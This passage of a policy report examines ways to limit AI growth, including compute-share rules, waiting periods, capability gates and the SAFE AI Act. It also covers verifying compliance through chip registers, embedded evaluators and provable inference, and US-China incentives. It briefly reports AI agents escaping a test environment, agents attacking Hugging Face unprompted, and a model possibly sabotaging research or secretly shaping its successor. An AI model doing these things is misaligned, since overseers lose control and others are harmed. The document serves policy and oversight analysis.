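A company could get around the 70% share by having an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buying the results, or by training on its customers' conversations. The group would ban both.

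The publication rule deals with a harder problem. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator could not reliably separate the two. If a company must publish its code and results, it pays for any advance in capability but shares the benefit with its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's best algorithms, because they would then have to reveal those algorithms. The group therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and would start the share at 5% before raising it to 25%.

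A limit on the share of compute a company spends on research does not stop its research compute from growing. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on research and the rule cuts that to 5%, a tenfold reduction. If its total compute grows 2.5× a year, the 5% will equal its old research compute in two and a half years. To keep research compute constant, the regulator would have to keep shrinking the share.

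The group's alternative is to let companies use only older AI models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could then release their newest model to the public before using it for research. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. It would hold companies back little if AI turns out not to speed up research very much, so people who doubt that danger have less reason to oppose it. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and if safety work were exempt, companies could label other work as safety work.

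In the group's model, the compute shares start when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The group assumed that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so about 10% of the company's compute would still contribute to progress. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the shares did at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher ones. This is an advantage if, as the group believes, later stages will be more dangerous and time is worth more once AI can help with safety research.

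In August, the group's ideal was to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work causes an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. In one illustration, the chance of takeover is 75% with full-speed development and about 40% under the rule. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

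Unlike a compute limit, a limit on risk would reward a company for choosing a safer method. But it depends on estimates that nobody can check against experience, and companies would press the assessors for low figures. The forecasters later became more doubtful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours caps on research compute for now.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who does not want a slowdown himself, proposed a simpler rule for those who do. In a post on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), he suggests that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else may. He argues that the frontier then cannot advance, by definition, but the second-placed lab could use the leader's model to overtake it, and the leader could keep working with its older models. The rule would do more to keep labs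 close together than to slow them down, whereas most growth limits tend to protect whoever is ahead.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) leaves the method mostly open. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes principles for a law and rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

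One of the principles is a minimum waiting period between finishing an AI model and using it to build the next one. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

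Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than the proposed 60 to 90 days, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

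A waiting period delays a lab by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let the lab work *s* times as fast. In a wait of *W* days, the lab does work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so it is delayed by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model would speed up research by a quarter, a 14-day wait delays the lab by about three days and a 90-day wait by 18. If it would double the speed, the delays are seven days and 45. The rule therefore slows labs most when each model is a large improvement on the last.

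The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the delay is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the loss of human control. He calculates that six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. That total leaves out any progress made during the waits, so the real delay would be shorter.

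Lifland reports longer delays for the version proposed for law:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. In the model, the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps it throughout the period of rapid progress, although the company has promised only an experiment.

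A law would probably not cover every small improvement. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a lab could release a series of models that each fell just short of that. SALT II's 5 percent rule led to a similar dispute over which missiles counted as new. The law would also need to define when training ends. A lab could declare an early version finished to start the waiting period, then keep training it during the wait. Counting from the last change to the model would prevent this, but every later correction, including a safety fix, would then restart the waiting period.

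Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped Anthropic move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities to safety and related work, which reduces another input to research.

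The postponement does little to slow AI capabilities, however, so the security work is the stronger reason for it. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect. Researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run starts later but produces a better model. Churchill similarly argued that a navy got better battleships by designing them later.

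### Limits that rise only when safety improves

Moving ceilings and waiting periods let development continue on a timetable, whether or not safety research keeps up. One commenter on the 0.2 target wanted a moratorium until researchers understood AI better, and pointed out that climate targets do not include a fixed temperature increase per decade. A gated limit is a compromise between a moratorium and a timetable, since it allows growth but requires evidence first.

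Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on AI growth on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew.

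The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the proposal does not say where to set it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal also names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for a lab that breaks the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

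Downes is right that the proposal as it stands would not stop anyone, but a version with the details filled in could be very strict. If developers could not show that they could monitor a more capable model, the limit would stay in place indefinitely. Under the 1936 naval treaty, by contrast, the limit on gun size rose automatically when Japan refused to accept it. Whether the limit stays or rises by default matters more than the wording about safeguards, because developers will always be able to present some evidence and somebody has to judge whether it is enough. If the labs judge their own evidence, the limit will probably rise whenever they are ready to pass it.

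According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. Amodei's principles also include a gate, which Parekh describes as capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. The leaders of both companies therefore support the same basic structure, though Amodei wants it in legislation and Altman and Brockman address their proposal to the labs.

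### The power to set limits by law

The SAFE AI Act would let a US government agency require growth limits but would not set them in advance. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would impose safety requirements on developers of frontier models, with civil penalties for violations, and would allow states to adopt stricter rules.

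*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft that goes further than the other two major AI bills before Congress. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. The center could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim thinks these powers together would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

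The wording is broad enough for most of the rules already described. A bound on capabilities could be a yearly number of index points, and a bound on inputs could be a compute ceiling or a cap on research compute. This flexibility is useful because the best unit may change, and Congress could not rewrite the law every time it did. But the limit would depend on the officials in charge, who could choose a bound so loose that it restricted nobody.

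Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, training compute would grow about elevenfold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but these orders would respond to particular dangers and would not slow ordinary growth. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor.

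### One developer under each rule

Suppose a developer has been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index. It then finishes a model so good at AI research that the developer's progress triples to 45 points a year, while its training compute keeps growing at 58% a year. The table shows the developer's gain over the next twelve months under each rule, assuming it complies and its pace does not change again.

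| Rule | Points gained in the first year |
|---|---|
| No limit | 45 |
| Training compute may grow 58% a year | 45 |
| 14-day wait | 44 |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 38 to 40 |
| Gate 30 points above the starting level | 30 |
| Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | 22.5 |
| Capability may grow 15 points a year | 15 |
| 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety research | 9 to 20 |

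The compute ceiling has no effect here because the developer is improving its methods while staying within the training compute limit. The ceiling would restrict the developer only if it counted better algorithms, as the 0.2 target was meant to. The gate does nothing for eight months and then stops progress unless the developer meets the safety condition. At the old pace, the developer would have had two years to prepare its evidence.

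The last row assumes that the developer used half its compute for research before the rule and, following the AI Futures Project, that 10% of its compute still contributes to capability afterwards. Progress falls to 9 points if it is proportional to research compute and to 20 if it is proportional to the square root of that compute. The same rule would have cut the old pace of 15 points to between 3 and 7, so unlike the capability ceiling, it also slows a developer that has not sped up.

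A regulator acting under the SAFE AI Act could choose among most of these limits. But if the developer's pace tripled on the day the bill became law, it could gain about 68 points during the 18 months, compared with 23 at its old pace.

The ranking changes if the developer triples its progress by buying chips and training much larger models. The compute ceiling would then prevent most of the acceleration, while the waiting periods and the nine-month rule would have little effect. A regulator that cannot predict the cause could combine a compute ceiling with the nine-month rule to slow both kinds of acceleration. Neither rule would slow progress from a breakthrough by human researchers that needed no extra compute. Only a limit on capability would do so, provided someone measured the model before the developer used it.

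## How compliance could be checked, and how fast

### How much a violator gains before discovery

A regulator that sets a compute ceiling also has to notice when a developer breaks it. Suppose the ceiling rises by *g* orders of magnitude a year, while a violator secretly lets its own training compute grow by *r*. The *detection lag*, *d*, is the time in years between the start of the violation and its discovery by the other parties. By then the violator's training compute exceeds the ceiling by a factor of

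10^((*r* − *g*) × *d*)

The table assumes a ceiling that rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. It compares a violator growing at the 2023 pace of 0.5 with one growing at the current pace of 0.7.

| Detection lag | Excess at the 2023 pace | Excess at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| Six months | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| One year | 2× | 3.2× |
| Two years | 4× | 10× |

At the current pace, the other parties have about seven months to catch a violator before it reaches twice the ceiling, down from a year at the 2023 pace. They also need time to respond. In 1938 the naval powers took almost five months to raise the battleship limit after asking Japan about its ships. A violator discovered after a year would already be at 3.2 times the ceiling, and would reach about five times the ceiling if the response took another five months.

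The formula assumes a gradual buildup. A developer that already owned enough chips could start one oversized run immediately, and inspectors would have to detect it before it finished. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months if it ran at half its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

Rapid growth makes a violation easier to spot once inspectors look. If their estimates could be off by 30 percent, they can't be sure of a violation until the excess is larger than that. An excess that large would take four and a half months to build up at the 2023 pace, but less than three at the current pace.

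Naval officials had far more time. Battleships took years to build, usually on slipways that foreign attachés could watch, and even Japan could not hide how many it was building. A government that discovered a rival's new battleship a year after work began still had at least two years before the ship could fight.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a party's declarations about its computing are accurate and rule out undeclared computing.

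The search for undeclared chips starts with the companies that make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that few companies are involved. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce these processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory. Monitors at these companies could count most new AI chips, though China's growing domestic industry would need its own monitors. The United States already controls exports of AI chips, but Baker and colleagues describe these controls as sweeping bans on countries,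 with no check on how a buyer uses the chips.

A count of new chips misses those sold before monitoring began. If total AI computing power keeps growing 2.5× a year, those older chips would make up 40 percent of the total after one year and 6 percent after three. Scher and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They are right if some fixed amount of compute is dangerous. But under a ceiling that rises every year, a hidden stock of fixed size matters less over time, because it eventually becomes too small for a run that exceeds the ceiling.

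A register would list each owner's chips and their location, so that inspectors could visit and check the entries. No international register exists, so Scher and colleagues suggest building one from compulsory reports, distributors' sales records and interviews with people who know how to build data centres. Parties would update it every 90 days. A violator growing at the current pace would exceed the ceiling by about a third in that time, so quarterly updates are frequent enough if the entries are accurate.

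Large data centres are the easiest part of the system to find from outside, because of their size and power use. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand draw 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for an industrial building. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Imagery shows only that a data centre exists, and Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement to stronger checks.

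The ceiling determines how small a site inspectors need to be able to find. The table shows how many H100s a training run requires, again assuming they run at half their top speed for 8-bit numbers.

| Training run | Chips to finish in 90 days | Chips to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed ceiling | 130 | 32 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's | 65,000 | 16,000 |

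A ceiling near the current frontier is much easier to police than a ceiling of 10^24, because anyone who broke the higher ceiling would need a data centre large enough for foreign intelligence agencies to find, even if the training run took a year.

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the owners use them. An operator could report which jobs it ran, on how many chips and for how long. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. They could also add up the computing used by all the declared jobs and compare the total with the data centre's power use. If the jobs explain only 60 percent of the computing that the power use implies, the operator would have to account for the rest.

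Baker and colleagues think both checks could work with existing chips, but they list several unsolved problems. Researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a given job should use and to confirm that the declared code and data are genuine. Rerunning jobs would also require small computing clusters that both sides trust.

Devices on or beside the chips could provide a more direct record. Some AI chips already have relevant security features, such as a check that the chip starts only with approved software. A chip that kept a trustworthy log of its own activity would give inspectors the most detailed view, but a government would have to trust the supplier, which might be a company in a rival country. A *network tap* records the data passing between chips. Both sides could examine the tap before installing it, and some versions would work with chips already in use. Baker and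 colleagues expect that a determined government could defeat both kinds of device until researchers make substantial progress.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions would take months. Writing more than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and still expected two to five years. Owners would then need one or two more years to retrofit existing chips.

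Cryptography may help with narrower questions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing requirements. The proofs could show evaluators that they are testing the model the company uses. If a rule allowed only older models to do AI research, a proof could show that an old model wrote a piece of code, but not that the new model was idle. The proofs do not count training operations, so they cannot enforce a compute ceiling.

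*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That is far too much to prove every answer, but proving a random one in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the computation.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, check seals and confirm that switched-off machines stay off. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to do similar work at nuclear sites. In Iran, its inspectors learned things that satellites could not have shown. Governments have no equivalent agency for AI.

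Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them the readiest options. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is 87 percent when 100 people know, but only 33 percent when 20 do. A frontier training project needs many people, which makes detection more likely, but a government can choose them for loyalty and punish those who talk.

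Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself. The 1936 naval treaty had no such rule, which weakened the American case for raising the battleship limit when Japan refused to answer questions.

Baker and colleagues group the strongest checks into six layers. Three are technical (chip features, network taps, and sensors such as power meters) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence agencies). They think each could eventually verify compliance alone, so using several provides a backup if one fails.

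Using several layers should also speed up detection. If one layer has a 10 percent chance each month of exposing a violation, it takes ten months on average to find one. Three such independent layers would take less than four months, and six about two. At the current pace of buildup, a violator would be at 2.6 times the ceiling after ten months but only 1.2 times after two. The real improvement would be smaller because the layers overlap. Whistleblowing, interviews and much espionage all depend on the same people talking.

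### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed design for combining these checks. It is a halt rather than a growth limit, because its ceiling is not meant to rise until AI development is safe, but a growth limit could use much of the same design.

The draft lets anyone carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans larger runs, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It also bans further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP.

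The ceiling is about one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. It is not unusually strict compared with other proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would begin regulating models at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, though some would allow larger runs under supervision.

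Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, into declared and monitored facilities. A cluster of 16, the largest allowed outside these facilities, cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Scher and colleagues admit that small clusters would be challenging to find.

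The draft's governing council, initially the United States and China, could also limit the rate of buildup by capping the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly. It is meant to prevent a party from stockpiling chips before it quits.

Restricting chips does not stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. A growth limit near the frontier would have the same problem. Training a model as capable as Grok 4 in 90 days would take 65,000 chips, but only about 2,400 three years later, and a site of that size might go unnoticed.

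A single discovery can also bring several years' worth of progress at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7.2, according to the same research. Other proposals deal with this by revising the threshold. Of those reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, one calls for annual meetings and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical agency could change the thresholds immediately, but the council would have to approve the change for it to last beyond 30 days.

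MIRI also wants to ban certain AI research. Inspectors would look for unapproved methods in monitored training runs, and governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find banned work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is still the least convincing part of the plan, because researchers can develop ideas without a large data centre and the boundary between banned and permitted research would need constant interpretation.

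The agreement would leave most chips in use, so a party that quit could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI services running. They estimate that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. In the version published in July 2026, they still thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new capabilities or training methods could weaken it.

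### Capability and algorithmic progress

A power meter cannot show that a lab has found a better training method, and outsiders cannot test a model they do not know about. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but the scores of its unreleased models rule that out.

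Even with access to every model, evaluators have imperfect tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute says evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. This is a bigger problem for a gated limit, where developers have to show that a more capable model is safe, than for a limit on yearly gains. To check yearly gains, evaluators need only apply the same tests to successive models and make sure that no developer is holding back a better one.

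Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because evaluators need to know how much compute produced each result, and companies guard this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive details the company cannot share publicly. Someone therefore has to see the figures inside the company and report on them.

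### Embedded evaluators

*Embedded evaluators* are outside specialists who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise to pace development verifiable and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September 2026 without waiting for other companies.

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. Apollo's example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

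Evaluators began to get deeper access in early 2026. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

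METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law had barred the scores from rising more than 1.5 times as fast as before, METR's main estimate would have suggested a violation, but Anthropic could have pointed to other analyses that put the figure below the limit.

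The finding also came late. METR published it in November 2026, about thirteen months after the faster period began, and by then Anthropic had made as much progress as would have taken roughly two years at the old rate. Evaluators who stayed in the company permanently could report sooner, but they would get new capability scores only when the lab finished a model, and one or two new scores are rarely enough to tell whether the trend has changed.

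Access to private data let METR check Anthropic's public August report and contradict the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the participants as METR and three research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Neither assignment is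 to measure how fast OpenAI's capabilities are growing.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the pilot falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

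The restrictions matter more for enforcing a limit than for safety research, because evaluators learn where to look partly from casual conversations, and a company breaking a limit would have a strong reason to control them. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which would at least let readers judge how much to trust a favourable report.

### When monitoring reveals too much

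In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to threaten that state. If even the minimum needed to prove compliance reveals too much, both states will keep arming, although they would save money by stopping. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the great-power competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

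For AI, the problem is mildest with chip counts, which reveal roughly how much computing power a party has but not how to build its models. The chips' locations are more sensitive, because a government that feared attack would see a register of them as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues, however, consider it an advantage that chips in a few declared sites would be easier to disable if a party cheated.

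Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are even more sensitive, because anyone who copies them has the model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored as 8-bit numbers, fit on a portable drive. Most checks on compute do not require inspectors to see the weights. A power meter, for example, cannot read them. Baker and colleagues want trusted devices to analyse sensitive data without showing it to the other side. FlashProve uses a type of proof designed to convince a checker without revealing the underlying data.

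MIRI's draft would expose more, since its technical agency could request access to code and data and copies of trained models. The draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from the site. Newly trained models would also be small by current standards, so a leak would do limited damage. Under a growth limit that allowed frontier training to continue, the same powers would give inspectors access to the most valuable models in the world, so such a limit could not safely include them.

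Coe and Vaynman's argument fits trade secrets best, because the data that best show how fast a lab is improving can also show its rivals how to improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

METR's role is a partial solution. It saw the evidence, published its main conclusions, and could disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report, and wants Congress to obtain the full version. This arrangement can work within one country, where a legislature can demand what the public cannot see. It would be much harder between the United States and China. Neither government is likely to trust evaluators chosen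 by the other, and a joint team would have to examine the training methods each side most wants to keep from its rival.

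## Whether rivals would sign and keep an AI growth limit

Inspectors can show a government or company that its rival is keeping a limit, but the two rivals will sign only if each expects to do better with the limit than without it. That depends on how fast each thinks both would grow without the limit.

### Who gains from an equal limit

Suppose a leader has 100 units of AI computing power and its rival has 40. Without a limit, the leader would triple its compute every year, while the rival might quadruple its own or only double it. The table shows each side's compute after two years, and the rival's as a percentage of the leader's.

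| | Leader | Rival able to quadruple | Rival able only to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 900 | 640 (71%) | 160 (18%) |
| Each may grow 50% a year | 225 | 90 (40%) | 90 (40%) |
| One ceiling for both, starting at 100 and rising 50% a year | 225 | 225 (100%) | 160 (71%) |

An equal percentage limit holds the rival at 40 percent of the leader's compute. A rival that could have quadrupled its compute without the limit loses by signing, while one that could only have doubled it gains. A common ceiling helps the rival in both cases, because it restrains the leader immediately and the rival only once it has caught up. Japan wanted a common ceiling for navies in 1935, but the leading naval powers refused.

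Slower growth also lengthens the leader's head start. If both sides triple their compute every year, the rival reaches 100 units ten months after the leader does, but if both grow by 50 percent a year, the gap is two years and three months. The rival would therefore wait much longer for any ability that appears at a particular amount of compute.

### When both sides can still gain

If both governments cared only about their relative strength and made the same forecast, no limit could leave both better off. But governments also want to save money, which is one reason they might agree to a limit. Japan accepted 60 percent of American battleship strength in 1922 partly because it expected to do worse in an expensive race. Saving money is a weaker reason to limit AI, because the chips used to develop it can also earn money from customers.

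A shared danger is a better reason. Suppose each side values an outcome by its share of the two sides' combined compute, and there is a probability *p* that a race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The rival that could quadruple its compute would have 42 percent of the total after a two-year race, but only 29 percent under the equal percentage limit. If the limit removed the danger completely, the rival would prefer it when

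0.29 > 0.42 × (1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above about 31 percent. When the rival is slow, the leader has to make the sacrifice, but it gives up proportionally less. Its share falls from 85 percent to 71, so it would accept the limit if *p* were above 16 percent.

A limit can be worth signing even if it only reduces the danger. The AI Futures Project's illustrative odds of disaster are 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under regulation. With those odds, regulation raises the fast-growing rival's expected share from 10 percent to 17 percent, even though the rival ends up with less compute relative to the leader. But a government that puts the danger at 1 percent would refuse to give up more than a very small part of its share. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster might refuse at any level of danger.

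Differences between the two sides' forecasts can make a limit easier or harder to agree on. If the leader fears that the rival will reach 71 percent, and the rival fears falling to 18 percent, both will be glad to settle at 40. If both are confident, the leader expects to be far ahead and the rival expects to catch up, so neither wants an equal limit.

### The commitment problem

Even when both sides would gain from an agreement, one may not trust the other to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon called this a *commitment problem* in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large and rapid shifts in power are a common cause of this problem.

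For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so it expects 50 from a war. Next year its chance will be 30 percent. The rising state would then expect 60 from a war and would have no reason to honour a settlement that gave it less. That would leave the declining state with at most 40, so it fights now. Both would be better off if the rising state could commit to giving up 60, because the declining state would get 60 instead of 50 and the rising state would keep 40 instead of 30.

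If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, the rising state would honour a settlement that gave its opponent up to 55 percent, and the two would have no need to fight. A growth limit can therefore reduce the commitment problem by slowing the shift in power. But the limit is itself a promise, and it is hardest to trust when breaking it would quickly give a large advantage.

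In AI, the equivalent of going to war early could be refusing to slow down. A leading country might promise to share the benefits of its most advanced systems and never use them to coerce anyone. Its rival would have to rely on that promise after losing the power to punish a breach. Inspectors could count the leading country's chips but could not verify how a future government would use its advantage.

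### The United States and China in 2026

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity of the world's AI supercomputers and that China had 15 percent. The American lead in models is much smaller. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts it at about seven months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight. Chinese companies narrow the gap by using algorithms discovered in America and by *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's output).

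American export controls already act as a growth limit on China alone. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy. He added that China had ordered few of them while it developed its own chips and was probably many years behind.

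The United States appears to expect China to stay far behind in chips, while China is investing in its own industry in the hope of catching up. If both governments are as confident as this suggests, they are too confident to accept an equal limit. But public statements are a poor guide to private forecasts, and China may be avoiding American chips mainly because Washington could cut off the supply.

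The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a Chinese promise to limit growth, but each side would have to trust the other. If China then broke the limit, the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. If the United States delivered the chips gradually, China would have to slow down now in exchange for shipments that a later administration could cancel.

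So far, the United States and China have agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks. They made the decision at a Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, which is also a reason for China to say little in them.

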